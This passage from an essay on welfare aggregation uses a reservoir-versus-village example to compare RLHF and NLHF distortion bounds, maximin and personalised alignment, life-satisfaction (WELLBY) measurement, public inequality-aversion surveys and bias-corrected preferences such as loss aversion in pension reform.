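In the reservoir case even a small β hardly helps. Suppose that a dollar is worth the same utility to everybody, and that losing a home, which most villagers priced at $80,000, has a utility of −1. A city household's gain of $150 then has a utility of 0.001875. If the ten households that refuse to sell also lose 1 each, the sum is

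50,000 × 0.001875 − 100 × 1 = −6.25,

so a planner who knew everyone's utilities would not build. Now suppose that each household makes one comparison, with β = 5. City households choose the reservoir only slightly more than half the time, but there are 500 of them for every village household, and the reservoir's expected share is 50.135%. If the villagers' loss were ten times as large, it would be 50.134%. The villagers already choose the reservoir less than 1% of the time, so they have almost no way to express a greater loss. If nobody made mistakes, the reservoir would get 99.8%.

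Developers rarely ask the whole population, so their sample may also leave out the village. A random sample of 1,000 households would contain two from the village on average, and about one such sample in seven would contain none.

### The randomly drawn labeller

A planner that always picks the option with the highest reward would build the reservoir. But a trained chat model usually chooses its responses with some randomness, giving some more often than others. To work out how this affects people's welfare, Wojtowicz and colleagues define a model's impact as the average effect of its choices on the features people care about, compared with choosing at random. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, the impact determines how much better or worse off the model makes each person.

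They proved that a model trained by RLHF on pooled answers has the same expected impact as a lottery that, for each query, draws one of the labellers (the people whose choices supplied the training data) and answers as that person would. The result requires the labelled queries to resemble those the model later receives. It also applies to a model that chooses between responses with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. With stronger optimisation, the model would move towards always giving the response with the highest reward.

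In the example above with β = 50, such a model would choose the harmful option about 60% of the time, lowering average utility by 0.26 each time. This is better than always choosing that option but worse than always rejecting it. If nobody made mistakes, a planner using this method would build the reservoir with a probability of 99.8%. The villagers' chance of blocking it would be proportional to their numbers, however much they stood to lose.

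How much this matters depends on what people disagree about. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that participants in their data on kidneys and donated food mostly agreed about which considerations should count in a patient's or recipient's favour, but differed over how much. With that kind of disagreement, following one participant at random loses little welfare. On chat responses and trolley problems, participants often wanted opposite things. With the reservoir, an intense minority opposes a mild majority, which is the pattern behind the lottery's worst case.

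### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measured the loss by a method's distortion. They divided the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility that the method achieves, and took the worst case over all possible populations. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that the method may achieve only a quarter of the highest possible average utility. The definition assumes an unlimited number of participants, so the loss doesn't come from a small sample.

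They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 25 when β is 50.

An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 5, and suppose there are many options. About 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from option A and 0 from every other option. Everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.02 from each of the others. The first group chooses A more than 99% of the time, and the rest choose it 47.5% of the time. Overall, A and every other option each win exactly half their comparisons, so no analysis of the answers can identify A. Yet A's average utility is 0.048 and each of the others' is 0.019, so a method that chooses another option delivers about two-fifths of the average utility it could have.

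Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches this limit. It looks for a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in more than half of comparisons, rather than fitting a reward. This distribution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each try to offer the response that people prefer, which gives the method its name. When the model is free to choose any response, NLHF is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If three options beat one another in a cycle by equal majorities, it picks each a third of the time. A single reward can't represent such a cycle, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes as a critical limitation of RLHF.

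The table shows how the distortion of the two methods compares.

| Method | Model free to choose any response | Model must stay close to a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| NLHF | D | D |
| RLHF | Between about β (for large β) and D² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

The exponential losses arise when people compare one set of responses and the model has to choose from another. Suppose β is 10 and there are three responses. Nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B, while one person in 1,000 gets 1 from B and nothing from A or C. On average, A is worth about 100 times as much as B. But if nearly all the comparisons are between C and either A or B, then B wins 0.10% of its comparisons, mostly because of the few people who prefer it, and A wins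 0.06%, so B gets the higher reward. If the reference model hardly ever produces C and the new model has to stay close to it, RLHF will steer the new model to B. NLHF would use the few direct comparisons between A and B, of which A wins 73%.

In this example the method errs in favour of a tiny minority, so pooled training does not always side with the majority. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether such extreme losses can occur when the responses people compare are typical of what the reference model produces. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues concentrate on the mismatch between the compared responses and the reference model's typical output. They study a version of RLHF that caps the rewards and defend the method as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

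Neither a better match nor NLHF would help the village much. With only two options, maximal lotteries and a Borda count both pick whichever option wins more comparisons. Both would therefore select the reservoir in the β = 5 example, although the sum of utilities is negative. The loss of total utility there is only about 6%, but if the villagers' loss were ten times as large, both methods would still select the reservoir, even though leaving the valley alone would be worth 10.7 times as much as building.

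### Remedies

The direct remedy is to estimate each person's utilities separately. If someone answers the same questions often enough, their utilities can be inferred from the pattern of their mistakes, up to an added constant. A planner who did this for everybody could in principle find the option with the highest average utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted separate preferences for each participant in all four of their datasets.

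These estimates are poor at measuring how strongly people feel, because the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the product of β and the gap in utility. A careful person with a mild preference can therefore give the same answers as a careless person with a strong one. Analysts usually assume that β is the same for everyone, which makes anyone who answers consistently appear to care a lot. If a villager rejects the reservoir every time, a larger assumed loss always fits her answers better, so the best-fitting loss is infinite. Analysts avoid this by penalizing large utilities, but then the size of the penalty determines how much her home counts.

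Asking about risks can reduce the problem. A planner could ask the villager to choose between a 1% chance of losing her home and the certain loss of the village bus service. If she is indifferent, losing her home is 100 times as bad for her as losing the bus service. Harsanyi's theorem requires utilities of this kind. They still don't show how her loss of a bus service compares with a city household's loss of one.

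To make people's utilities comparable, analysts often normalise them, for example by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. This prevents anyone from gaining influence by exaggerating all their answers. But when there are only two options, everyone's utilities become 0 and 1, so the sum only counts how many people prefer each option. The reservoir would win by 50,000 to 100. With more options, a person who cares intensely about all of them still gets the same range as a person who hardly cares about any.

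Maximin training is another way to protect people with a lot to lose. Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF try to maximise the utility of whichever group does worst. If the planner measures utility as a change from the present, the villagers do worst under the reservoir, so it leaves the valley alone. It would do the same even if each villager stood to lose only $200 and each city household stood to gain $10,000. But if it measures how well off people are overall, maximin could favour building the reservoir, because some city households might be worse off than any villager would be even after the flood. A less drastic alternative is to maximise the sum of utilities while keeping each person's welfare at or above a minimum.

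Another approach is to give different people different responses. A chat model can tailor its responses using information about its users, such as their settings and past conversations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that achieves the bound D within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. It needs only one comparison per person. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

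The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one comparison per person, simulated from the ratings, and measured each group's utility using other people's ratings. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Personalisation works for coffee because each drinker can have a different cup, but the city and the village have to share one decision about the valley, so a planner still has to choose between them.

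Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest at least detecting where people disagree. Their method predicts a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. They tried it on a dataset in which half the labels recorded which response was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful. They then tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to misbehave. An ordinary reward learned from the pooled labels scored the harmful response higher for 25% of them. When the researchers scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, one version of their method reduced this to 13%. That version judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary reward.

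A planner could use such pessimistic scores to avoid options that some people find terrible. But the villagers make up only 0.2% of the households in the reservoir case, so even with a perfect prediction of everyone's utilities, a 1% cut-off would fall above all of them, on a city household that gains from the reservoir. To protect the villagers, a developer would have to know how small the group was before choosing the cut-off.

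### Participatory allocation systems

In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published WeBuildAI, a framework for letting the people a system affects help build its objective. They developed it with a charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped train a model of their own views on who should receive a donation. For each delivery, the models ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a Borda count. Participants could see whose views the system was combining, which is impossible with a single pooled reward. But the count did not measure how strongly anyone felt, so a food bank about to run out had no more influence than one with full shelves and a mild preference.

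Freedman and colleagues gave the public's views a narrower role in kidney exchange. Their score only breaks ties between equally large sets of transplants, so a mistake in the estimated utilities can change who gets a kidney but can't reduce the number of people who get one.

The heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues gave people much more control, because the utility combined from their answers determined the whole policy. The researchers asked about system-wide results instead of choices between two patients because they think people should say what a transplant system should achieve and an algorithm should work out how. One question offered a plan with 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities.

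The researchers shared the survey with academic communities and used the answers of the 26 people who finished it. Each answered between 17 and 74 questions and then ten test questions. The estimated utilities predicted 76% of the test answers. On average, the respondents gave a weight of 0.37 to the years of life gained per donor heart and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients got 0.09, and the distance that hearts travel got 0.04.

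In a simulation based on real patients from 2019, the policy that maximised this utility raised the years of life gained per heart from 4.5 under the current American policy to 10.1. Hearts travelled 731 miles on average instead of 610. However, a simple rule that always chose the patient with the most years to gain reached 92% of the best achievable score, three points less than the optimised policy. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on knowing the respondents' exact weights. Using those weights did raise the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients from 61% to 66%.

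Because comparisons don't fix the unit of a person's utility, Zilberstein and colleagues rescaled each respondent's weights to a common size before taking the averages above. This choice removes differences in how strongly respondents care. Suppose one respondent is waiting for a heart and cares enormously about survival, with a weight of 10 on survival and 0 on distance. Another cares little about the system but would like hearts to travel less, with weights of 0 and 0.1. After rescaling, their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average is (0.5, 0.5). The sum of their original utilities would have put 100 times as much weight on survival as on distance.

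The result also depends on the rescaling method. The researchers describe two methods, one that makes each person's weights add up to 1 and one that makes the squares of the weights add up to 1. Take a person who cares only about survival and another who cares equally about survival and distance. Under the first method their weights are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so survival has three times the weight of distance in the average. Under the second they are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so survival has 2.4 times the weight. Rescaling doesn't change how either person would answer any question, so further comparisons couldn't show which ratio is right.

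## Adding up reported well-being

A planner can start with a scale that everybody shares instead of rescaling each person's utilities. Government statisticians ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Researchers estimate how events such as losing a job change the answers, and a planner can then choose the option that raises total life satisfaction the most. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports that almost 90% of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now ask this question.

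### Why ask how life is going

The prices people name and the choices they make depend on predictions. A villager who names a price for her house has to guess what life would be like in another one. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) cites evidence that people can be wrong about what will make them happy, and that the jobs they take and the neighbourhoods they move to don't always suit them. A planner who used reported well-being would still have to predict how satisfied the villagers would be, but could base that prediction on how satisfied other people were after similar moves.

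The ratings also pick up harms that are hard to price. The UK government gives the example of unemployment, which makes people unhappier than the lost income alone would. A rich household's rating also counts no more than a poor one's.

Researchers look for statistical relationships between people's well-being ratings and their circumstances, so respondents don't have to work out how a policy affects them or even know that it exists. This leaves little room for protest answers, but it makes cause and effect harder to establish. HM Treasury acknowledges that low well-being may harm people's job prospects, so the well-being gap between employed and unemployed people may overstate the effect of losing a job.

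### Counting in WELLBYs

A WELLBY, or well-being year, is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year. The Unjournal, an organisation that evaluates research, traces the unit to a 2020 article by Frijters, Clark, Krekel and Layard. If s is a person's expected rating in a given year with a policy and s₀ the expected rating without it, the policy's total is

W = Σ (s − s₀), added up over every person and every year.

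A scheme that raised 40 people's ratings by half a point for two years would produce 40 WELLBYs.

To compare this with the scheme's cost, British officials convert it into money. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* gives the multiplier as £13,000. CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, puts the current figure at £15,920 in 2024 prices. The original £13,000 was the middle of a range. According to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, the bottom was set to match the official value of a year in good health, and the top came from estimates of people's willingness to pay (WTP) for higher life satisfaction. So WTP still affects the result, although officials apply the same price to rich and poor.

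Suppose flooding the village lowered each of its 250 residents' life satisfaction by one point for three years. The loss would be 750 WELLBYs. The ten households that refuse to sell would count like any others, since they can rate their lives without naming a price. The planner wouldn't have to choose between WTP and willingness to accept (WTA) for the villagers. If life satisfaction falls more after a loss than it rises after an equal gain, the total would reflect that.

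The city has 125,000 residents, so a gain of 0.002 points each over the same three years would cancel the village's loss. No ordinary survey could detect such a small gain. The ratings in Layard and Oparina's sample have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 2.3 points, so researchers would need about 20 million people with the reservoir and 20 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Britain's official survey samples just over 300,000 adults a year. If a study found no significant effect on the city, the total might or might not favour building.

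The planner could estimate the city's gain indirectly, from the $7.5 million that its households would pay. If a WELLBY is worth $20,000, which is close to the British figure, the city would gain 375 WELLBYs and the planner would not build. If a WELLBY were worth less than $10,000, the planner would build. But this calculation relies on WTP, which the method was supposed to replace, and the decision depends on an official price that neither the city nor the village helped set.

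The length of time also matters. A reservoir might supply water for 50 years, and an average gain of 0.00012 points over that time would be enough to offset three bad years in the village.

### Many aspects of well-being

People sometimes choose a life they expect to be less satisfying. Someone might stay in her village to look after a parent, even though she thinks she would be happier elsewhere. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) therefore proposed asking about many aspects of people's lives and using stated preferences to decide how much each aspect counts.

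They compiled a list of 136 aspects from works of philosophy, psychology and economics. They then presented about 4,600 Americans with pairs of hypothetical options that differed on a few aspects at a time, such as a little more of one and a little less of another, and asked which option each person would choose. From these choices, they estimated how much a small improvement in each aspect was worth relative to the others. If w₁, w₂ and so on are a person's ratings of the different aspects, the change in utility u is approximately

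Δu ≈ (∂u/∂w₁)Δw₁ + (∂u/∂w₂)Δw₂ + …

Happiness, life satisfaction and health had some of the largest weights. Several aspects that governments measure less often had weights at least as large, including the well-being of one's family, financial and physical security, a sense of meaning, and freedom of choice. When respondents compared policies for the whole country instead of options for themselves, political rights and compassion towards people who struggle also had high weights.

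Benjamin and colleagues concede that answers to such abstract questions can't be an unbiased measure of what people really prefer. They defend the method by arguing that the alternative is to let experts decide what matters in other people's lives. They add that people may answer hypothetical questions more thoughtfully than they act, which could make the answers a better guide to welfare.

The index is reliable only for small changes. Suppose compensation greatly improved a villager's financial security, but she lost touch with her neighbours. People usually care more about an aspect of life when they have less of it, so weights estimated before the flood would understate how much she missed her neighbours afterwards. If her index fell, she would be worse off, but a rise would not prove that she was better off.

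### A small step from the present policy

In *Aggregating Local Preferences to Guide Marginal Policy Adjustments* (2013), the same economists set out a rule for combining such indices across people. An agency first picks a unit for each policy, which is the most it would let the survey change that policy in one step. It then estimates how one unit of each policy would affect the well-being index of each group in the population. For a group g, these effects form a list of numbers v_g, which can be drawn as an arrow pointing in the direction the group would most like policy to move. The agency rescales every arrow to a length of 1 and adds them up, weighting each by the group's share of the population, n_g:

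policy change = Σ n_g × v_g / |v_g|, where |v_g| is the length of the arrow.

One example has two groups, the old and the young, and two policies, a tax on spirits and spending on national parks. One unit of the tax is $1.25 per gallon, and one unit of park spending is $125 million.

| Group | Share of population | Effect of one unit of tax | Effect of one unit of park spending | Arrow rescaled to length 1 |
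|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | +3.75 | −2.5 | (0.83, −0.55) |
| Young | 60% | −3.75 | +3.75 | (−0.71, 0.71) |

The weighted sum is (−0.09, 0.20), so the agency would cut the tax by about 11 cents a gallon and spend about $25 million more on parks.

The rule treats everyone alike without comparing the size of one person's utility with another's. It also gives people little reason to lie. If an agency added up ratings, people could gain influence by using the whole scale from 0 to 10. Under this rule, each group's arrow has a fixed length, so a group can change only its direction. For a small enough policy change, the group does best by pointing the arrow in the direction it prefers. Benjamin and colleagues call this property first-order strategy-proofness. If some change would benefit every group, the rule moves policy at least partly in that direction. When groups disagree, their arrows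 partly cancel out and policy changes less.

They limited the rule to small steps because people find it hard to imagine how they would feel in unfamiliar circumstances, researchers can estimate the effects of small changes more credibly, and governments usually adjust policies instead of designing them from scratch. The protection against lying also depends on the step being small. Even then, whoever sets the units can influence the outcome, so the economists want an independent, non-political agency to set them. Repeated steps might also cycle through the same policies.

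If the reservoir were the only policy, the rule would amount to a vote, and the city would win. Adding other policies would help the villagers, because their arrows would point almost entirely against the reservoir, while a city resident's might point mostly towards lower taxes or better schools. But the villagers would win only if the reservoir component of a city resident's arrow, which has length 1, were below about 0.002. The reservoir is also too large a change for the rule. An agency could use the rule to decide whether to raise the water behind an existing dam by a few centimetres, but not whether to submerge a village.

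### Asking the public how to add up

A WELLBY total values a one-point gain the same whether the person gaining it is miserable or content. Manski (2025) observes in *What is the General Welfare?* that economists usually have to assume a social welfare function of this kind because society hasn't supplied one. Some researchers have tried to find out which function the public would choose.

Layard and Oparina surveyed 2,068 British adults in August 2025. They set the value of raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked respondents to rate each higher step from 0 to 100. The median answer was 80 for a move from 4 to 5, and 50 for a move from 8 to 9. The researchers summarised the answers with the function

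S = (1/(1 − α)) × Σ Uᵢ^(1−α),

where Uᵢ is person i's life satisfaction and α measures aversion to inequality. When α is 0, S is a plain sum, and as α grows, the least satisfied person comes to decide everything. A small gain for someone at level U counts in proportion to U^(−α). The median estimate of α was 0.48, so a gain for a person at 4 counts 2^0.48, or about 1.4 times, as much as the same gain for a person at 8. The raw median answers give a ratio of 1.6.

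In an example from Layard and Oparina, one policy raises the reported well-being of 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and another raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second produces more WELLBYs, but with the public's weights the first scores 100,000 and the second 75,000.

About 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and their answers implied an α of −0.10, close to a plain sum. Among the 27% who said the questions made complete sense, α was 0.61. The estimates also varied with how people rated their own lives, from 0.57 for those who gave a 4 to 0.14 for those who gave a 10. A developer who used 0.48 for everyone would average over real disagreement as well as confusion.

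Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 British adults to choose between policies. One policy gave everyone the same quality of life, while the other left some people better off and others worse off. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. The researchers varied the proportion of people who would lose out to find the point at which each participant would switch policies. Leaving aside choices that involved deaths, 87% were averse to inequality. The median participant gave a loss four times the weight of an equal gain, so they would accept the unequal policy only if fewer than one person in five lost out. When the same people made choices about risks to themselves, the median participant weighted losses 2.2 times as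 heavily as gains. Inequality aversion did not differ noticeably between supporters of the left and the right.

The two surveys give very different weights. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's results but only about 2 to 12 in Cooper and colleagues', depending on how one combines the participants' answers. Some of the difference may come from people overestimating small chances of a bad outcome. When Cooper and colleagues adjusted for this, the aversion to inequality weakened but did not disappear.

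In the reservoir example, suppose the villagers' reported satisfaction fell from 4 to 3 and the city's residents were at 8. With a plain sum, a gain of 0.002 points per resident would still offset the village's loss. The required gain would be 0.003 points with an α of 0.48, and roughly 0.016 to 0.1 with the weights from Cooper and colleagues' survey. The villagers' protection therefore depends heavily on how researchers put the question to the public. If the villagers were initially as satisfied as the city's residents, an α of 0.48 would give nearly the same result as the plain sum.

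Other experiments gave participants only people's rankings. In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) showed 423 German legislators how groups of five citizens had ranked three unnamed political foundations. The legislators decided which foundation would receive €30, knowing that one of their decisions might be carried out. In one case, three citizens ranked A first and B second, while the other two ranked B first and A last. About three-quarters of the legislators chose B, the compromise. The legislators also estimated how much citizens would pay to have their first, second or third choice receive the money. Choosing the foundation with the highest total would have meant picking the compromise in 30% of cases, but the legislators picked it in 56%. Members of the public made similar choices.

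One way to describe such choices is to give an option 1 point for each person who ranks it first, s points for each who ranks it second, and none for each who ranks it last. A Borda count sets s at ½. *Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021) found that over 60% of participants chose as if s were above ½, which favours compromise, and that few followed the majority. It found a similar pattern in the United States and Sweden.

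With only two options there is no compromise to choose, so suppose the planner added a pipeline that would bring water from elsewhere, and everyone ranked it second. The reservoir would score 0.998 points per person and the pipeline would score s, so the pipeline would win only if s were above 0.998. In the legislators' experiment, the smallest minority was one person in five, and even then only a quarter of the legislators chose the compromise. Their choices don't show whether anyone would set s above 0.998 to spare a minority of one in 500.

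### If the villagers get used to it

People adapt to many changes, and their ratings drift back towards the old level. If the villagers recovered after one year, the loss would be 250 WELLBYs, and if they never recovered, it would reach 7,500 after 30 years. The three-year duration assumed above therefore matters as much to the decision as the one-point fall.

Adaptation also raises a moral objection to using the ratings at all. Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting hardship may learn to be content with very little, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are doing well. A planner that maximised WELLBYs would have a reason to impose losses on the people whose ratings recover fastest. A villager might rate her life at 7 again after three years and still believe that the city had wronged her.

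Defenders can reply that recovery is good and a planner should count it. If the villagers would be content after three years, an objective that counted 30 years of misery against the reservoir would be wrong. People also don't adapt to everything. HM Treasury reports that satisfaction stays low for as long as people are unemployed, and that people don't get used to noise or unpleasant working conditions. They adapt least to things that keep drawing their attention. Finding out whether losing a village is like that would take studies that follow displaced people for years.

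Those studies would show how long the fall in satisfaction lasted, but they wouldn't answer Sen's objection. The index of many aspects partly answers it, because a villager's ratings of her freedom of choice or her family's well-being could stay low after her overall satisfaction had recovered.

### If people use the scale differently

Two people with the same level of well-being may rate it differently, one as a 7 and the other as a 5. A constant difference of this kind cancels out when researchers measure changes. But suppose one villager's ratings range from 2 to 10 over her life and her neighbour's range from 5 to 8. The same setback might lower the villager's rating by 1 point and her neighbour's by 0.4, and the planner would count the villager's loss as more than twice as large.

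Layard and Oparina admit that comparisons between people are imperfect, but point out that life satisfaction correlates with people's circumstances and behaviour, which would be unlikely if everyone used the scale completely differently. They also cite evidence that when people answer the question twice, their two answers differ by about the same amount at every level of the scale, which suggests that the points are evenly spaced. Cooper and colleagues reply that even if people perceive the steps as equal, it doesn't follow that each step is worth the same.

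The policy-adjustment rule avoids the problem by ignoring the size of people's ratings. But it also ignores real differences in how much people stand to lose, which are the villagers' main argument against the reservoir.

A less drastic remedy is to ask everyone to rate the same invented lives. Cooper and colleagues described five people's work, relationships and fitness, and the median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Someone who rates all five between 5 and 8 is probably using a narrower part of the scale, and researchers can adjust for that. Benjamin and colleagues warn that a policy can also change how people use the scale. A villager whose rating had returned to 7 after the move might have adapted to her new life, or she might now call a worse life a 7. Researchers could therefore ask the villagers to rate the same invented lives before and after the move.

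## Correcting preferences for bias before adding them up

A planner that adds up well-being ratings avoids the mistakes people make when choosing, but it also ignores their choices. Some economists would instead correct people's choices, so that the objective counts what each person would choose if they knew the relevant facts and made no errors. In the reservoir case, the question is whether the $50,000 gap between a village household's willingness to pay (WTP) and its willingness to accept (WTA) is such an error.

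### The case for correcting

If someone reaches for a glass of cleaning fluid, thinking it is water, handing her the glass would follow her choice but wouldn't give her the water she wants. John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, wanted the sum to include only people's "true" preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

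Adding up many people's answers doesn't remove an error they share. If every village household overstates its loss by $50,000, the total is wrong by $5 million. A planner who leaves the answers alone and enters $80,000 for each home is still making a judgment, because this treats all of the villagers' reluctance as a real preference, whether or not anyone has thought about it.

### Ranking options only where choices agree

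Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a cautious rule for dealing with inconsistent choices. It relies on the idea of a frame, which they call an ancillary condition. This is a feature of the situation that can change what someone chooses, although the planner doesn't consider it relevant to how well off they will be. Examples include the order of a list and a label that marks one option as the status quo. The rule ranks A above B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the frame. If C(X, d) is what the person would choose from a set of options X in frame d, then

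A ranks above B if B is not in C(X, d) for any frame d and any X that contains both.

Bernheim and Rangel proved that these rankings never form a cycle, so a planner can't make a series of improvements and end up back at the start. If a person would choose an option in some frame, the rule never ranks another available option above it. Of all the rules with this property, this one ranks the most pairs of options.

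Suppose someone would want at least $7 to sell a mug but would pay at most $3 to buy the same mug. The rule ranks $8 above the mug and the mug above $2, because she would choose that way whether or not she owned it. It doesn't rank the mug against $5, because she would keep a mug she had at that price but wouldn't buy one. If a dollar matters equally to a village household however much money it has, the rule doesn't rank the home against any sum between $30,000 and $80,000. The city's total gain is $75,000 per village household, which is within that range.

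The rule gives almost the same rankings as standard theory when frames barely affect choices, but it ranks fewer options as frames matter more. An analyst can get more rankings by excluding choices that people made in confusing or manipulative frames. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want analysts to justify what they exclude. In one of their examples, a person prefers x to y when choosing at the moment of consumption, but y to x when choosing in advance. An analyst could discard the immediate choice as a lapse of self-control, or the earlier one because the person couldn't yet appreciate what she would be giving up, and her choices alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

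### Making the judgement a number

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, accept that somebody has to make this judgement and write it into the objective as a number. They studied defaults, such as the pension contribution rate that employees get if they do nothing. Many employees stay with the default, as if switching would cost them some amount γ. If u(x) is the value of option x, an employee who switches behaves as if they got u(x) − γ, while their actual welfare is

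u(x) − πγ.

The normative weight π is the share of the apparent cost that counts as real. It is 1 if people keep the default because choosing takes real effort, 0 if they keep it only out of habit, and in between if they overestimate the effort. Goldin and Reck note that the endowment effect could fall anywhere on this scale, since economists disagree about whether it affects welfare.

They proved that the best policy can depend on π. When π is low enough, the planner should make everyone choose, for example by removing the default, because people then get the plan they like best and the effort hardly counts. When π is close to 1, forcing everyone to choose is the worst option. In data from one American firm, the best policy changed when π passed 0.08, or about $160 for the median employee. Above that point, the firm should set the default that the fewest employees would leave. This assumes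 that employees choose well when they choose. The low threshold makes the planner's judgement easier, because a planner who can't put an exact figure on π may still be confident that it is above 0.08.

### The reservoir at different values of π

The same method works for the village. Suppose that loss aversion explains the whole gap between WTP and WTA, and that each dollar matters equally to a household however much it has. A home is then worth $30,000 without loss aversion, and loss aversion adds another $50,000. A planner that counts a share π of the extra amount records a loss per household of

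$30,000 + $50,000 × π = $30,000 × (1 + 1.67π).

| π | Loss per household | Village's loss | City's gain minus village's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | $3 million | +$4.5 million |
| 0.5 | $55,000 | $5.5 million | +$2 million |
| 0.9 | $75,000 | $7.5 million | 0 |
| 1 | $80,000 | $8 million | −$0.5 million |

The planner rejects the reservoir only if π is above 0.9, so a planner who thinks loss aversion is mostly a real preference but partly a mistake could still flood the village.

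The table again uses $80,000 for the ten households that refuse any sum. If the planner took their refusals literally, their loss would be infinite for any π above zero and $30,000 for a π of zero. The threshold also falls if part of the gap has another cause, such as the lack of a substitute for the home. If half the gap comes from that and counts in full, the loss is $55,000 + $25,000 × π, and the planner rejects the reservoir when π is above 0.8.

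A planner may not know π. In *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Naik and Reck (2024) treat the problem as a conflict between people, each holding one frame's preferences. They find that a planner that dislikes this uncertainty will value policies that do reasonably well under every interpretation. Suppose loss aversion is either entirely a bias or entirely a preference. A planner that maximised the expected total would build unless it was at least 90% sure that loss aversion was a preference. A planner that looked only at the worst case would not build, because building could lose $0.5 million, even though it might give up a gain of $4.5 million.

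### Moving the reference point

So far the villagers' reference point has stayed fixed, but policies can change what people regard as normal. Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, worked out what such a change does to welfare. In their model, a person chooses an amount x of some good and spends the remaining money y on everything else. With a reference point r, welfare is

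W = u(x) + y + π × v(x, r).

In what Reck and Seibold call simple loss aversion, the loss term v is −Λ(r − x) when the outcome x is below the reference point r, and zero otherwise, where Λ is the extra weight on each unit of loss. People choose as if π, the weight on v, were 1. Reck and Seibold let the planner set π to 1 if loss aversion is a preference, or to 0 if it is a bias, but not to anything in between.

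When the reference point moves, welfare can change in two ways. The direct effect is the change in the loss that people feel if they go on behaving as before. The behavioural effect is the benefit or harm from the change in their behaviour, leaving feelings of loss aside. For a small move, the total is

(1 − π) × behavioural effect + π × direct effect.

If loss aversion is a preference, people were already choosing what was best for them, so a small change in their behaviour barely affects their welfare. If it is a bias, their feelings of loss are left out of the welfare calculation, but a change in behaviour can improve their welfare by correcting a mistake.

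Suppose the normal retirement age is 65, and each year of work after it feels like a loss of €5,000. Leaving that feeling aside, Anna would gain €3,000 by working until 66, so she retires at 65. Ben would gain €9,000 from working another year and €7,000 from a second, so he works until 67 and feels a loss of €10,000. If the government raises the normal age to 66, Anna works the extra year and is €3,000 better off whatever the value of π. Ben still retires at 67, but his felt loss falls to €5,000, which makes him better off only if π is 1.

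Raising the normal retirement age lowers the amount of leisure people regard as normal. Reck and Seibold proved that, under simple loss aversion, lowering this reference point never makes anyone worse off, whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference. π affects only the size of the gain. This is surprising because the dispute over π had seemed to prevent economists from evaluating such policies.

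### The German pension example

Reck and Seibold applied the model to German workers born in 1946, whose normal retirement age was 65. These workers were about 30 times as likely to retire in the month they reached that age as the pattern in surrounding months would predict, although the pension rules gave them a financial reason to keep working. From this, Reck and Seibold estimated that working past the normal age feels like an extra loss worth 46% of gross wages.

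They then simulated two reforms that would each delay retirement by 4.5 months on average. One raises the normal retirement age to 66, and the other raises the bonus for working past 65 from 6% to 10.44% of the pension per year. The totals include the effect on the government's budget.

| Reform | Welfare per worker if loss aversion is a bias (π = 0) | Welfare per worker if it is a preference (π = 1) |
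|---|---|---|
| Normal age raised to 66 | +€7,638 | +€8,749 |
| Larger bonus for working longer | +€8,219 | −€523 |

The bonus pays people to move further past an unchanged reference point. This adds €8,743 of felt loss per worker, which counts toward welfare only if π is 1. The best bonus is therefore 7.8% a year if the loss counts and 20.4% if it doesn't. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, as Reck and Seibold adapt it, ranks one policy above another only if it is better at both values of π. The rule therefore favors raising the normal retirement age, but it can't rank the larger bonus against the present one.

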